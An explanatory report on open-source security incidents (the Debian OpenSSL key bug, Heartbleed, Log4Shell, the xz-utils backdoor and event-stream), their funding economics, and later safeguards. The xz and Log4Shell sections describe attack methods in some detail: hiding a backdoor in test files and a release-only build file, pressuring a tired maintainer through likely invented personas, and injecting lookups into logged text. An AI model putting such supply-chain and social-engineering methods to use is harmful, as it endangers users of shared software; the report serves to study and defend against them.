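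OpenSSL had also largely stopped using Coverity, a program that scans source code for likely mistakes, by the time the heartbeat code was added. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, searched the descriptions of OpenSSL's code changes and found mentions of Coverity between 2006 and January 2009, then none until May 2014. It is doubtful that Coverity would have caught the flaw, since Walden also cites research on why such tools had difficulty finding Heartbleed.

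Paid security professionals found the flaw. Neel Mehta, who worked in security at Google, discovered it on 21 March 2014, and Google told OpenSSL on 1 April. The security firm Codenomicon found it independently the next day. OpenSSL published the corrected version on 7 April. Debian and a few other distributions had less than a day's warning, and Ubuntu and Cisco had none.

### How many sites were exposed

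Many websites installed the fix before anyone could count the vulnerable ones, so Durumeric and colleagues estimated a range. Their figures cover the encrypted sites among the million most popular.

Between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable at first, including at least 44 of the top 100 sites. For the upper limit, the researchers found that 60% of these websites supported heartbeat messages two days after the announcement, and that 91% of those ran server software known to be affected, which gives about 55%. For the lower limit, they used older data on websites that supported two newer versions of the encryption standard, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as heartbeats. About 32.6% supported at least one of them, and 72.7% of those ran affected server software, which gives 23.7%.

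Most of these websites did not need heartbeats. The feature was mainly useful for a different kind of connection, but OpenSSL switched it on by default. An administrator who wanted to turn it off had to rebuild the library from its source code.

All of the top 100 websites had the repair within 48 hours. Among the million most popular sites, about 11% of the encrypted ones were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, and 3% almost two months later.

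Far fewer website owners replaced keys that attackers might have stolen than installed the repair. Durumeric and colleagues followed the websites that were still vulnerable on 9 April. Over the next month, 73% installed the repair but only 10% replaced their certificates, and 14% of those kept the old private key, so their new certificates did not protect them if that key had been stolen. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) found the same problem among vulnerable websites with "Extended Validation" certificates, a premium type. Weeks after the announcement, owners had not replaced 67% of these certificates and had not cancelled 88%.

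Server owners patched Heartbleed somewhat faster than they had patched the Debian bug, but they replaced certificates more slowly. Durumeric and colleagues suggest that they were slower because the danger was less certain. Every key made with Debian's flawed package was guessable, whereas Heartbleed exposed a key only if somebody had attacked that server and the leaked memory contained the key.

The researchers searched stored network traffic and found no sign of an attack before the announcement, though the records covered only four networks and parts of the period. The first attempt they saw came less than 22 hours after the announcement.

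The researchers also tested whether notifying network operators directly helped. Three weeks after the Heartbleed announcement, they emailed half of the operators who still had vulnerable machines. Eight days later, 39.5% of them had begun installing the repair, compared with 26.8% of those not yet contacted. The few who answered a survey already knew about the flaw, but some had missed particular machines or did not control them.

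### Whether lack of money caused the flaws

Before Heartbleed, much of the world's encrypted traffic depended on OpenSSL, which had two main developers. The project received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to an account by Steve Marquess that Walden cites. Almost 1,500 problem reports and requests were waiting for an answer. The project had no policy for handling vulnerabilities and no plan for releases, and it still supported a version from 2005.

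Lack of money is a weaker explanation for the Debian bug. Roeckx found the time to trace the warnings and ask for advice, but he did not submit the finished change to OpenSSL. Reviewing it would have taken one person a short time. Edge thinks OpenSSL would very probably have rejected the change, and Cox thinks a developer who saw the old and new versions side by side would likely have spotted the mistake.

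The two projects also disagreed about where Roeckx should have asked. Ben Laurie, a member of OpenSSL's core team, said that openssl-dev was not the place to discuss OpenSSL's development. But OpenSSL's website, which would have been easy to correct, described the list as being for exactly that, and the address Laurie recommended did not appear in OpenSSL's documentation.

Money may still have played an indirect part. According to a reader who commented on Edge's article, Laurie agreed that OpenSSL should be easier to contact but thought the project probably lacked the resources to improve this. The reader argued that volunteers' time was poorly allocated, because Debian had enough people to maintain its own modified copy of OpenSSL while the original project was short of help. Cox was surprised that Debian had no engineer whose job was to understand OpenSSL and check local changes to it.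 Paying someone might have filled that role, but so might assigning it to an experienced volunteer.

The case for blaming a lack of money is stronger with Heartbleed. Two main developers with so many unanswered reports had little time to consider how an attacker might misuse a minor new feature. More paid staff could have reviewed the change more carefully or gone back over old code. But a well-paid reviewer can also miss a missing check. Large companies that used OpenSSL had the money to examine it themselves, yet Google's employee found the flaw two years after its release. Leaving heartbeats switched off for websites that had no use for them would also have required no extra money.

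Neglected code contributed to the Debian bug and probably made OpenSSL harder to review in general. Cox blames the bug partly on OpenSSL's clever, badly organised code, in which an essential line looked just like a harmless one. Walden says the code at the time of Heartbleed was complex and hard to understand, which discouraged new contributors. Volunteers would rather spend less time on upkeep such as tidying old code, and a project without full-time developers easily postpones it.

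### What changed at OpenSSL

By December 2014, OpenSSL had grown from two main developers to fifteen members, four of them paid and full-time. A new industry funding program covered two of the salaries, and donations covered the other two. In June 2014, the project had listed lack of code review among its problems. From July, a core team member had to review and approve every change, and by 2017 at least two people with commit access had to do so.

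The developers then cleaned up the code. In early 2015 they reformatted all of it consistently, and over the following months they removed old files and support for outdated machines and insecure methods. Walden estimates that OpenSSL shrank by about 11%. It later grew again as developers added features, but most measures of its complexity continued to improve until at least the end of 2019.

Outsiders became much more involved after Heartbleed. In the 16 years before it, 51 people appear as authors of code changes, compared with 554 in the five and a half years after. About 60% of the later group made a single change. Part of the increase may come from OpenSSL's move to GitHub, which made it easier to contribute.

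Many more flaws also came to light:

| Period | Reported vulnerabilities | Average per year | Average severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | 64 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| 2017 to 2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

Only five of the 91 vulnerabilities found from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 were in older code, which suggests that earlier counts were low because people had searched so little. Walden concludes that the number of known vulnerabilities is a poor measure of a project's security.

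These figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from money, because salaries, publicity, new rules and outside researchers reached OpenSSL at about the same time. Walden also studied only this project and interviewed one of its developers. Unpaid people did some of the later work, and Walden did not separate their contributions from those of paid staff.

Automated testing also improved. OpenSSL had 42 tests of individual parts of its code when Heartbleed became public, and 152 by 2019. It also adopted fuzz testing, in which a program sends the software huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs to see what breaks. OpenSSL's records give the method of discovery for only 16 vulnerabilities, all found by fuzz testing. The method is well suited to finding flaws like Heartbleed because it can try false lengths that a reviewer might not think of.

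It would probably not have caught the Debian bug, since nothing crashed and each run produced numbers that looked random. OpenSSL's stricter review rules would not necessarily have stopped the bug either, because they cover changes to OpenSSL's own code. A distribution can still alter its copy without asking the project to review the result.

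## What did Log4Shell show about companies that rely on volunteer code?

Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java library Log4j, became public in December 2021. It came from a feature that worked as its author intended, unlike Heartbleed and the Debian bug, which were programming mistakes. Volunteers maintained Log4j, and many companies and government departments used it, often without knowing.

### How logged text could run outside code

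Most server programs keep a log, a running record of events such as logins, searches and errors. Log4j writes these records for programs written in Java. Some of the logged text comes from strangers. For example, a website may record whatever name a visitor typed into its login form, even if the login failed.

Log4j also fills in placeholders, called lookups. For example, it replaces `${sys:user.name}` with the name of the account running the program. In *Lookup support for JNDI resources*, Woonsan Ko (2013) asked the project's mailing list about lookups that would use JNDI, a part of Java that fetches data or objects by name, sometimes from another server. Ko wanted each web application to have its own log file, and a JNDI lookup could tell Log4j which application an entry came from. Ralph Goers, a maintainer, replied that this "should be easy to do" and invited Ko to send the code.

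The maintainers reviewed Ko's code and accepted it on 18 July 2013, a day after the formal request, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The board, made up of officials and security executives, investigated Log4Shell for the US government.

The wording of the request helps explain why the reviewers saw a useful feature. In *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, Ko asked for lookups "in the configuration", the settings an administrator writes. Anyone who can edit those settings already controls how the program keeps its logs, so a JNDI lookup there looks fairly safe. But Log4j also carried out lookups in log messages, which could contain text from strangers.

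An attacker could therefore type a placeholder containing the address of their own server into a login form. When the website logged the failed login, Log4j found the placeholder and requested the missing value from the attacker's server. The reply directed the website's program to Java code, which the program loaded and ran. The attacker could then do whatever that program could do, such as read customer records. In the game Minecraft, an attacker could run code this way by sending a chat message.

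The Apache Software Foundation, the charity that hosts Log4j, describes the flaw as a combination of intentionally designed features and says few people in 2013 knew JNDI could be dangerous in this way. In 2016, speakers at the Black Hat security conference showed how to attack programs through JNDI and advised against doing what Log4j did, but their advice never reached Log4j's maintainers.

The maintainers may have had other doubts about the feature. SegmentFault, a website for programmers, quotes a tweet in which the maintainer Volkan Yazıcı said that the team disliked it but had to keep it so that older programs would still work. The tweet suggests that removing the feature earlier would have caused problems for users, but it doesn't show that the team knew attackers could use it to break into systems.

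### From the first report to the fourth repair

On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed Apache a description of the flaw, its location in the code and a working demonstration. Apache thought an embargo was impractical because so many organisations used Log4j. The maintainers discussed the fix in public pull requests from 29 November, added it to the code on 5 December and tagged a test version the next day, without a security notice.

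On 9 December the engineer wrote again to say people were discussing the flaw on the messaging service WeChat. A Chinese security company had posted a partly hidden screenshot of an attack. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought the company might have worked out the flaw from the test version, but could not confirm this. Apache released the repair on 10 December, earlier than planned. Within five days of the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second.

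The first repair was incomplete, and three more followed that month:

| Disclosed | What an attacker could do | Repaired in version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December | Run outside code through a logged message | 2.15.0 |
| 14 December | Run outside code despite the first repair | 2.16.0 |
| 18 December | Put a program out of action | 2.17.0 |
| 28 December | Run outside code after altering Log4j's settings file | 2.17.1 |

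Some early advice was incomplete too. Users who could not update at once were advised to switch off lookups in messages, but Lucy Menon reported to the project that Log4j would still carry out lookups in layouts, the templates that add details such as a user's name to each entry. *Disable JNDI by default* (Goers, 2021) switched off the whole JNDI feature unless an administrator turned it on. The change is time-stamped just after 4 p.m. on Saturday 11 December.

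In The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process*, Christian Grobmeier, another maintainer, attributed the run of repairs to the many people who were suddenly reading the code. Some of the flaws they found were unrelated to Log4Shell. As with OpenSSL, many of the readers came only after a disaster had made the project famous.

### Who did the repairs

An article on the website of UMBC, an American university, described Yazıcı as working 22-hour days for free. Grobmeier recalled in GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet* that some of the team stopped sleeping and they felt they had to fix the flaw within days or close the project. They received both support and abuse.

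Goers and other Log4j maintainers had jobs in the software industry and looked after Log4j in their own time. The maintainer Matt Sicker writes in *Become a sponsor to Matt Sicker* that the core maintainers were a few volunteers and that no company sponsored any of them to do the work. LWN likewise reported that nobody was paid to maintain it. A list of developers from Apache Logging Services names outside employers for Goers and others. The Apache Software Foundation says that its projects generally involve senior engineers whose employers expect to benefit, and gives Log4j as an example. That can be true even if no employer paid for the work.

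The maintainers also disagree about whether money would have prevented the flaw. Sicker thinks sponsors could have paid for deeper security audits, which might have found it much sooner. Grobmeier told The Record that a better-funded team would not necessarily have caught it, and said he would rather see more of Log4j's users help develop it.

The board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood JNDI's security risks could have found the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for one. Apache's developers told the board that automated tests would not have caught it. Such a reviewer would have been easier to find after the 2016 talk. Alvaro Muñoz, one of the speakers, reported one of the later Log4j flaws once the first was public. An audit fund might still have missed Log4j, because earlier attempts to list the most critical open-source projects had not identified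 it.

### Why a thousand users may not pay for one audit

The clean-up took far more work than a careful review of one small feature would have. One US cabinet department told the board it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, which is more than 16 years of full-time work for one person. A review would have prevented all of this work only if it had found the flaw before the first full release of Log4j 2 in 2014, because after that users would still have had to update.

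Many organisations with a lot to lose did not pay for a review, possibly because most of the benefit would have gone to others. Suppose that 1,000 firms use a library, and that a security audit costing 500 would save each of them 10. Together they would save 10,000, which is 20 times the cost, but a firm that paid for the audit alone would lose 490, so none of them pays for it.

If all the firms split the bill, each would pay 0.50 and come out 9.50 ahead. But a firm that expects the others to pay would do slightly better by not contributing, since it would save the full 10 and pay nothing. A firm that expects only 20 others to pay wouldn't contribute either, because its share would be about 24, more than it would save. The audit may never happen, although every firm would be better off with it. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from a shared good without contributing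 to its upkeep.

The outcome changes if one firm has much more at stake. A firm that would save 600 has good reason to buy the audit alone, and the other 999 then benefit for free. This may be one reason that very large companies such as Google pay people to look for flaws in shared code. The example also assumes that the audit will find the flaw. If the chance were only one in four, the firms' combined expected saving would be 2,500, still five times the cost, but each firm's expected saving would fall to 2.50.

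Lawfare's *Open-Source Security* treats the problem as a tragedy of the commons, like a shared pasture that farmers ruin by grazing too many animals. The comparison fits the maintainers' time better than their code, because companies can copy Log4j without using it up, but a maintainer who spends an hour answering one company can't spend that hour on another.

Free-riding explains only part of the problem, because a firm can't decide to let others pay for a library it has never heard of. Many organisations did not know where they used Log4j, and Apache had no list of users to warn. The board spoke to groups representing organisations that kept lists of their software's components, and none reported having used such a list to find Log4j. Better lists would tell firms what they depend on, but the firms would still have the same reasons to let someone else pay.

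The publicity around Log4Shell did not quickly bring in much money from companies. Log4j's maintainers had only three sponsors before the crisis, according to iTnews' *Log4j's project sponsorship skyrockets after critical bug exploitation*. Goers soon had 58, but most were individuals. Offering the maintainers money did not always get more of their time, either. Grobmeier told GitHub that many of the team declined funding when it became available, because of taxes or their existing jobs.

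### What paying customers get from curl

A project can make free-riding less attractive by selling something that non-paying users don't get. Daniel Stenberg's curl project, for example, offers support contracts. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl's paying customers also learn of serious flaws before the public does.

Apple has never been one of those customers. In a blog post on 25 September 2026, Stenberg marked 25 years since Apple first shipped curl with its desktop operating system. Every version since has included it. Apple has never sponsored the project, and the two have had no contact beyond a few attempts that mostly failed. Stenberg is proud that Apple uses curl, and he calls the arrangement "their choice and right".

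Curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026 so that they could rest, but they kept helping paying customers. Stenberg thought this might lead worried companies to sign up for paid support, but none did, and he concluded that commercial users were not worried. But a month may be too short for a large company to notice the pause and approve a contract.

Companies do contact maintainers when they want something. Stenberg describes a meeting with IT staff from a huge American power company, who asked the project to update an outdated copy of curl's code library that their security scanner had found on a Windows computer. Another program had installed that copy, and only that program's developers could safely replace it. The company had asked the wrong people because it did not know where its software came from. Stenberg earns his living from curl, so answering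 such questions is arguably part of his job, but an unpaid maintainer would have to answer them in their free time.

### What companies gain by contributing

Many companies do support the code they use. Most Linux kernel developers work on it for an employer, and companies have good reasons to pay them. Boysel and Lawson tried to measure the benefits of contributing in *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution* (2026), a study for the Linux Foundation. They surveyed 567 people who worked with open-source software, and 28% said their organisation used it without contributing.

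Respondents whose organisations did contribute estimated that each dollar spent on writing code for open-source projects returned $3.60 in benefits, and each dollar of direct financial support returned $2.40. Two-thirds said that maintainers responded faster to their security problems and bug reports after their organisations began contributing. Contributors also heard about important changes at least two months in advance, on average, and many found it easier to hire and keep good staff.

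Another benefit is less upkeep. If a company changes its own copy of an open-source program and keeps the change private, its staff have to fit the change into every new version. The average organisation in the survey kept 86 such copies, which took about 5,160 hours of work for each round of releases. If a project accepts the change, most of that work passes to its maintainers. This is fair if the company pays some of those maintainers, but an unpaid volunteer who accepts a company's new feature takes on work the company used to pay its staff to do.

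Boysel and Lawson also built an economic model of the 100 organisations that contributed most to 385 projects with links to the Linux Foundation. They estimate that these organisations invested $3.9 billion between 2018 and 2025 and gained $23.2 billion. The model is not an independent test of whether contributing pays, because it assumes that organisations contribute only when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs, and because Boysel and Lawson adjusted it to match the returns reported in the survey.

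The survey figures are fairly weak evidence too. They are respondents' own estimates, and some come from fewer than 170 people. Many respondents came from the foundation's members and subscribers. The foundation also sells memberships, and joining a foundation had the highest reported return of any kind of contribution, at $4.80 per dollar.

Even if the estimates are right, the problem in the worked example remains. Companies gain influence, faster answers and better recruits from projects they know and care about. Paying for an audit of a small library that came inside another supplier's product brings few of these benefits. The money is also concentrated, with five organisations making 37% of the investment in the model.

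### The Cyber Resilience Act and Log4j today

A government can also deal with free-riding by making companies responsible for the code they sell. Log4Shell helped bring about the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, according to *Lessons from Log4Shell* by Piotr Karwasz, who leads Apache's logging projects, including Log4j. The Act requires "due diligence" from manufacturers and introduces voluntary attestations (formal statements about the software) for open-source projects.

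Karwasz thinks much of what Log4j's maintainers have done since 2021 fits the Act's requirements. They rewrote the documentation, stated which versions they still support, and began publishing machine-readable lists of components and known flaws. They also stopped building releases on their own computers. But only two active maintainers do most of the work on Log4j, and Karwasz warns that pressure to comply with the Act will worsen this shortage unless projects find ways to support their maintainers.

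One plan is to sell consulting and attestations to companies and use the fees to support maintainers. This could avoid the problem in the worked example. A firm that would not pay 500 for an audit that everyone shares might pay 2.50 for a document that helps it meet its own legal duties, and 200 such payments would cover the audit.

The project is also working towards a rule that someone other than the author must review every change. Two people do most of the work, so each would have to read much of what the other writes. Karwasz believes reviewing every contribution is right for security, but admits it is "genuinely less fun" than the old way of working and that many open-source communities resist it.

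## How did an attacker become a trusted maintainer of xz-utils?

The review rule that Log4j's maintainers are working towards protects users only if the second reviewer is honest. In xz-utils, a file-compression tool, the second reviewer was the attacker. Someone using the name "Jia Tan" did useful work on the project for more than two years and became a maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers.

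Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and maintained xz-utils alone and without pay. Linux distributions use it to pack and unpack other software. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it.

### How Jia Tan earned trust

In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Russ Cox reconstructed the events from public emails and code changes. Jia Tan's first patch, on 29 October 2021, added a small settings file for text editors. Other harmless patches followed, and Collin first accepted one in February 2022.

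In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan might get a bigger role. Kumar answered that there would be no progress without a new maintainer.

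Collin replied on 8 June that he had not lost interest, but that his "ability to care has been fairly limited mostly due to longterm mental health issues". He added that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Ens expressed sympathy, then suggested that Collin hand over maintenance of one of the two versions. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably invented. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* reports that the complainers had no online presence beyond their brief exchanges about xz. Those who used the email service Proton Mail had encryption keys created on the day of their first message or a few days before. The key dates are not proof, because the owner of an old account can make a new key. According to Mastronardi's book about the case, *Half a Second* (2026), nobody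 has identified the person or group behind Jia Tan.

By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) classified every line Jia Tan changed and found that most were documentation and translations. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code competently, answered users' questions and announced new versions. Only eight of Jia Tan's code changes turned out to be malicious. Most of the rest was the kind of upkeep that contributors say they want to spend less time on, so a tired maintainer had good reason to welcome the help.

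### What each reviewer could see

The attacker split the backdoor into two parts and put the larger one in test files. A compression program needs damaged and unusual compressed files for testing, and these look like random data to a human reader. A note in the folder, written long before Jia Tan arrived, explained that many of the files had no source that was easier to read.

The smaller part was a few altered lines in a build file, which contains instructions for turning source code into a finished program. Jia Tan put the altered file in the release archive, the bundle of source code that distributions download, but not in the public repository. When Debian or Fedora built a package from that archive, the altered lines extracted the hidden code from the test files and added it to xz's code library.

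The attack targeted the program administrators use to log in to remote computers. That program does not normally use xz, but several distributions had modified their copies, and this made it load xz's library. Someone with the attacker's private key could then have run commands on an affected computer without logging in.

Jia Tan added the test files directly to the repository, without a pull request, though Collin, as co-maintainer, could see them arrive. Kekäläinen (2025), a Debian developer who audited the package, argues in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* that only another xz developer could have noticed anything odd, because Jia Tan had added test data but no test that used it. Even that would have looked more like carelessness than an attack, since many projects accept untidy changes. The repository lacked the lines that activated the hidden code, so reading all of its source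 code would not have revealed how the backdoor worked.

The distributions' packagers had access to both parts. Kekäläinen concluded that noticing the altered build file would have taken even a diligent packager an unreasonable amount of work. A new generated file in a release archive is normal. For example, the archive for a later, clean version of xz contained a generated setup script of more than 26,000 lines that was not in the repository. The only visible clue in the altered file was its version number, which was 30 instead of the genuine file's 3.

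Users received a finished program in machine code. They could see only how it behaved.

### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processing power on a development version of Debian. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen memory errors reported by Valgrind, the tool whose warnings led to the Debian key bug. He first suspected Debian's package, then found the backdoor in xz's own release archive.

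Freund warned Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March 2024 and published his findings the next day. Debian's "unstable" version had contained the backdoor for 31 days. Most distributions that had adopted the new xz had put it only in test versions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that the discovery was possible only because the project was open. Freund could trace the slow login from one project's code into another's without asking permission, compare the archive with the repository, and see which account had made the changes. Other people could then check his work and extract the hidden code within hours.

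The other view is that users were lucky. Freund wrote that he was not a security researcher, and nobody had assigned him to check xz. Kekäläinen thinks the backdoor would probably have stayed hidden for months or years if it had not slowed logins.

Luck seems to better explain why anyone began to look, although the slow logins were not the only symptom. Red Hat's distributions had started to show Valgrind errors caused by the backdoor on 4 March. Jia Tan published a false explanation and a fake fix, then quietly changed the hidden files to stop the errors. Other people had a chance to investigate, but they had no reason to doubt a maintainer who responded so quickly.

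Linus's law fits this discovery better than it fits Heartbleed, because the backdoor made a program misbehave and a user looked for the cause. A more carefully made backdoor might cause no delay or errors. Outsiders could still investigate it because the code is open, but nothing would prompt them to.

### Would pay or another reviewer have stopped it?

Paying Collin might have made the pressure campaign less effective. With paid time, he might have cleared his backlog of unanswered emails or looked for a helper he already knew. Tidelift's *the roi of paying open source maintainers* calls pay an essential step in avoiding such cases, though paying maintainers is Tidelift's business. Pay would not have cured Collin's illness, and a paid maintainer might also have accepted help from someone who had done good work for a year.

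Paid people missed the backdoor too, and the build file was as hard for them to read as it was for volunteers. Jia Tan emailed an employee of Red Hat, which sponsors the Fedora distribution, to get the new version into Fedora, and it went into a test release.

O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* puts more of the blame on open-source projects for tolerating abuse, which let the attacker badger Collin into accepting a second maintainer. Firm moderation would have taken little effort. It might have stopped Kumar, who was openly rude, but moderators would have found it harder to object to Ens, who mostly sounded concerned.

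Under a rule that two people must approve every change, Jia Tan would have needed Collin's approval to add the test files. Collin might have asked what they were for. But Jia Tan could have supplied a plausible test for them, and Collin still could not have read their contents. The rule would have applied to the altered build file only if it covered release archives as well as repository changes.

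With only two maintainers, each is the only check on the other. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) considers what would have happened if each release had needed signatures from two of three parties: a maintainer, someone from a distribution and an outside auditor. Jia Tan would then have had to steal a second signing key or get the release past one of the other two parties. The second signer would still have to examine the archive properly, which Kekäläinen thinks hardly anyone could do. Collin's project could barely find two maintainers, let alone three people for every release.

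### The event-stream takeover

The attacker who took over event-stream in 2018 needed far less patience than the xz attacker. Dominic Tarr had not used the package for years, and he gave it to a stranger, "right9ctrl", who asked for it. Right9ctrl made a few useful contributions, according to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, and in September added a dependency created for the attack. As with xz, the code on GitHub looked harmless, but the published package was different.

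The discovery was also similar, in that a programmer traced a strange warning from another program back to event-stream. By then people had downloaded the malicious code about 8 million times in two and a half months, according to Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream downloaded 8 million times*. The code targeted users of one bitcoin wallet, so most of those downloads did no harm.

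In dominictarr (2018), *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr wrote that he had made event-stream for fun, and warned that many other small packages had become a burden to their authors. Such an author may be glad to give a package away. Collin still cared about xz and gave up control slowly, which may be why the attacker took so long to become a trusted maintainer.

Others have since tried a quicker method. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, April 2024) describes a series of emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects. The senders wanted to become maintainers of a popular project to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities". The foundation gave them no access. It had also seen a similar pattern in two projects it did not host.

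### Safeguards since 2024

Several safeguards could make a repeat of the xz attack harder, but they check different things:

| Safeguard | What it checks | Likely effect on the xz backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Signed releases | Whether a known maintainer made the archive | None, because Jia Tan was a known maintainer |
| Reproducible packages | Whether a finished package matches its source package | None, because the source package already contained the backdoor |
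| Comparing the archive with the repository | Which files differ | Shows the altered file among many harmless ones |
| Building from the repository | Nothing, but it leaves out files that exist only in the archive | Blocks the backdoor in the form Jia Tan used |
| Building from both and comparing the results | Whether the extra files change the finished program | Probably reveals the backdoor |

Debian has gone furthest with reproducible packages. A package is reproducible if anyone who rebuilds it from the same source gets an identical copy. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages that failed this test could no longer enter "testing", the version that becomes the next stable release. The rule also blocks updates to packages that used to pass and no longer do. Packagers can ask for exceptions (Gevers, 2026).

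Reproducible builds protect users from someone who tampers with a package while Debian is building it. They would not have stopped Jia Tan, because xz was already reproducible, as Malka (2025) points out in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*. Anyone who rebuilt the package from the altered archive would have got an identical copy, including the backdoor.

Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on the day Freund raised the alarm. NixOS, the distribution Malka works on, cannot easily do the same because it needs xz before it has the tools to generate the missing build files, and one of those tools itself depends on xz. Malka therefore proposes building xz again later from the repository and comparing the two results. The comparison would have to use Debian's or Fedora's packaging tools to catch this backdoor, since Freund found that it activated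 only in builds made with those tools.

In the Debian mailing list thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat doubted that building from the repository would have prevented the attack, because Jia Tan could have put the altered file there instead. Another participant replied that more developers build and test from the repository, so more of them might have noticed. This is reasonable, but it again depends on someone happening to look.

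Kekäläinen examined Debian in October 2025 and found that these checks were far from universal. About 93% of its source packages had their history on Debian's own code-hosting site, but Debian did not require this, and packagers often uploaded versions they had not recorded there. Kekäläinen knew of no system that checked whether the source archives in Debian came from the original projects. Most packagers still worked alone, though Debian's *xz-utils* page now lists three people for xz, including Kekäläinen.

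On GitHub, a release can still contain something other than what its source code would produce. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* that an attacker used a developer's account to replace the finished programs in a release of OVHcloud's command-line tool with ones that stole secrets. The attacker hijacked an account that people already trusted, so better vetting of new maintainers would not have helped.

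Abandoned packages are also still easy targets. *Идеальный open-source* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Arch Linux urgently disabled a popular feature in the summer of 2026 after attackers took over neglected packages and published malicious updates.

### What the safeguards cost volunteers

The burden fell first on Collin, who had to review almost three years of Jia Tan's work, change by change, to make sure that nothing else was hidden in it. Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, his page on the incident, dates his first review notes to 15 April 2024 and the finished version to 29 May, when he also published clean releases. He opened an account for donations in January 2025.

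Checking release archives would add to every packager's work. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* calls this "hard and boring work for humans" and argues that people should spend the time on the source code instead. The PostgreSQL project creates its archives by a fixed procedure that anyone can repeat, so a computer can check them. But each project has to set up such a procedure itself, and volunteers may have other priorities.

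Maintainers in Tidelift's 2024 survey were spending about three times as much of their time on security as in earlier years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The xz attack may be one reason, but companies had also begun asking maintainers to meet stricter standards.

Grams reports in *In the wake of the xz utils hack* that 88% of respondents to the same survey had heard of the attack. Of these, 66% said they now trusted outsiders' pull requests less or felt they had to vet them more carefully, but only 37% said this about their co-maintainers. Yet Jia Tan had been a co-maintainer for more than a year before adding the backdoor. Many respondents had probably known their co-maintainers much longer than that, and one said so.

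More suspicion can also drive away the people a project needs. One maintainer told Tidelift that extra vetting seemed necessary, but added, "I cannot afford to be pushing people away." *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that some participants at an industry meeting in March 2025 said they assumed any code change might be malicious. A volunteer with a few hours a week can hardly check every change for malice.

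Screening people by their behaviour would not solve this. Przymus and Durieux point out that Jia Tan's rapid progress and long hours look suspicious only in hindsight, because keen, honest newcomers behave the same way. Suppose one in 10,000 would-be maintainers is an attacker, and a test catches every attacker but wrongly flags 2% of honest people. It would flag about 200 honest volunteers for each attacker. These numbers are invented, but attackers are surely rare enough for false alarms to outnumber them. Przymus and Durieux also warn that language models could make it easier to produce the believable contributions that earn trust.

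Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend that maintainers get to know one another, for example at meetings and events, and have a second developer review even a maintainer's changes where possible. This favours people who have been around for years. After the attack, a long-standing contributor to xz and the Gentoo distribution became xz's second maintainer. Collin stayed on, and in September 2026 he released version 5.8.4 with a fix for a newly found security flaw.

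## Do more reviewers find more flaws?

Heartbleed, the Debian bug, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor are famous because review failed. They show how a flaw can get past reviewers, but not how often this happens or whether more reviewers would have helped, since few people write about a flaw that a reviewer caught in time. For more systematic evidence, researchers have studied the records of large projects and run experiments in which people review code with known flaws.

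### Files that many people changed

If Linus's law holds for vulnerabilities, code that more people have worked on should contain fewer of them. Meneely and Williams (2009) tested this on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a commercial distribution. *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (Meneely, 2011) extended the work to the programming language PHP and the network traffic analyzer Wireshark.

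Meneely counted the developers who had changed each kernel file in the 16 months before release, then checked which files later needed a security fix. Of 10,454 files, 284 needed one. An average of five developers had changed each of these, compared with 2.2 for the other files. Among files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the rest. Vulnerable files in PHP and Wireshark also had more developers than other files.

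This is the opposite of what Linus's law predicts, but it doesn't show that extra people cause vulnerabilities. The vulnerable kernel files had been changed an average of 14.2 times, compared with 4.0 for the others, and every change can introduce a mistake. A file that interprets messages from strangers needs more work, and therefore more developers, than one that stores a list of error messages. It is also a more obvious place to look for vulnerabilities, and the study could count only those that had been found.

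Extra developers may still do some harm. Meneely compares them to cooks who don't talk to each other, so they add one ingredient twice and leave out another. But Meneely also describes a study of a large industrial system in which knowing the number of developers barely improved fault predictions based on the code and its history. The 20% of files predicted to be riskiest contained 83.9% of the faults when the predictions left out the number of developers and 84.9% when they included it.
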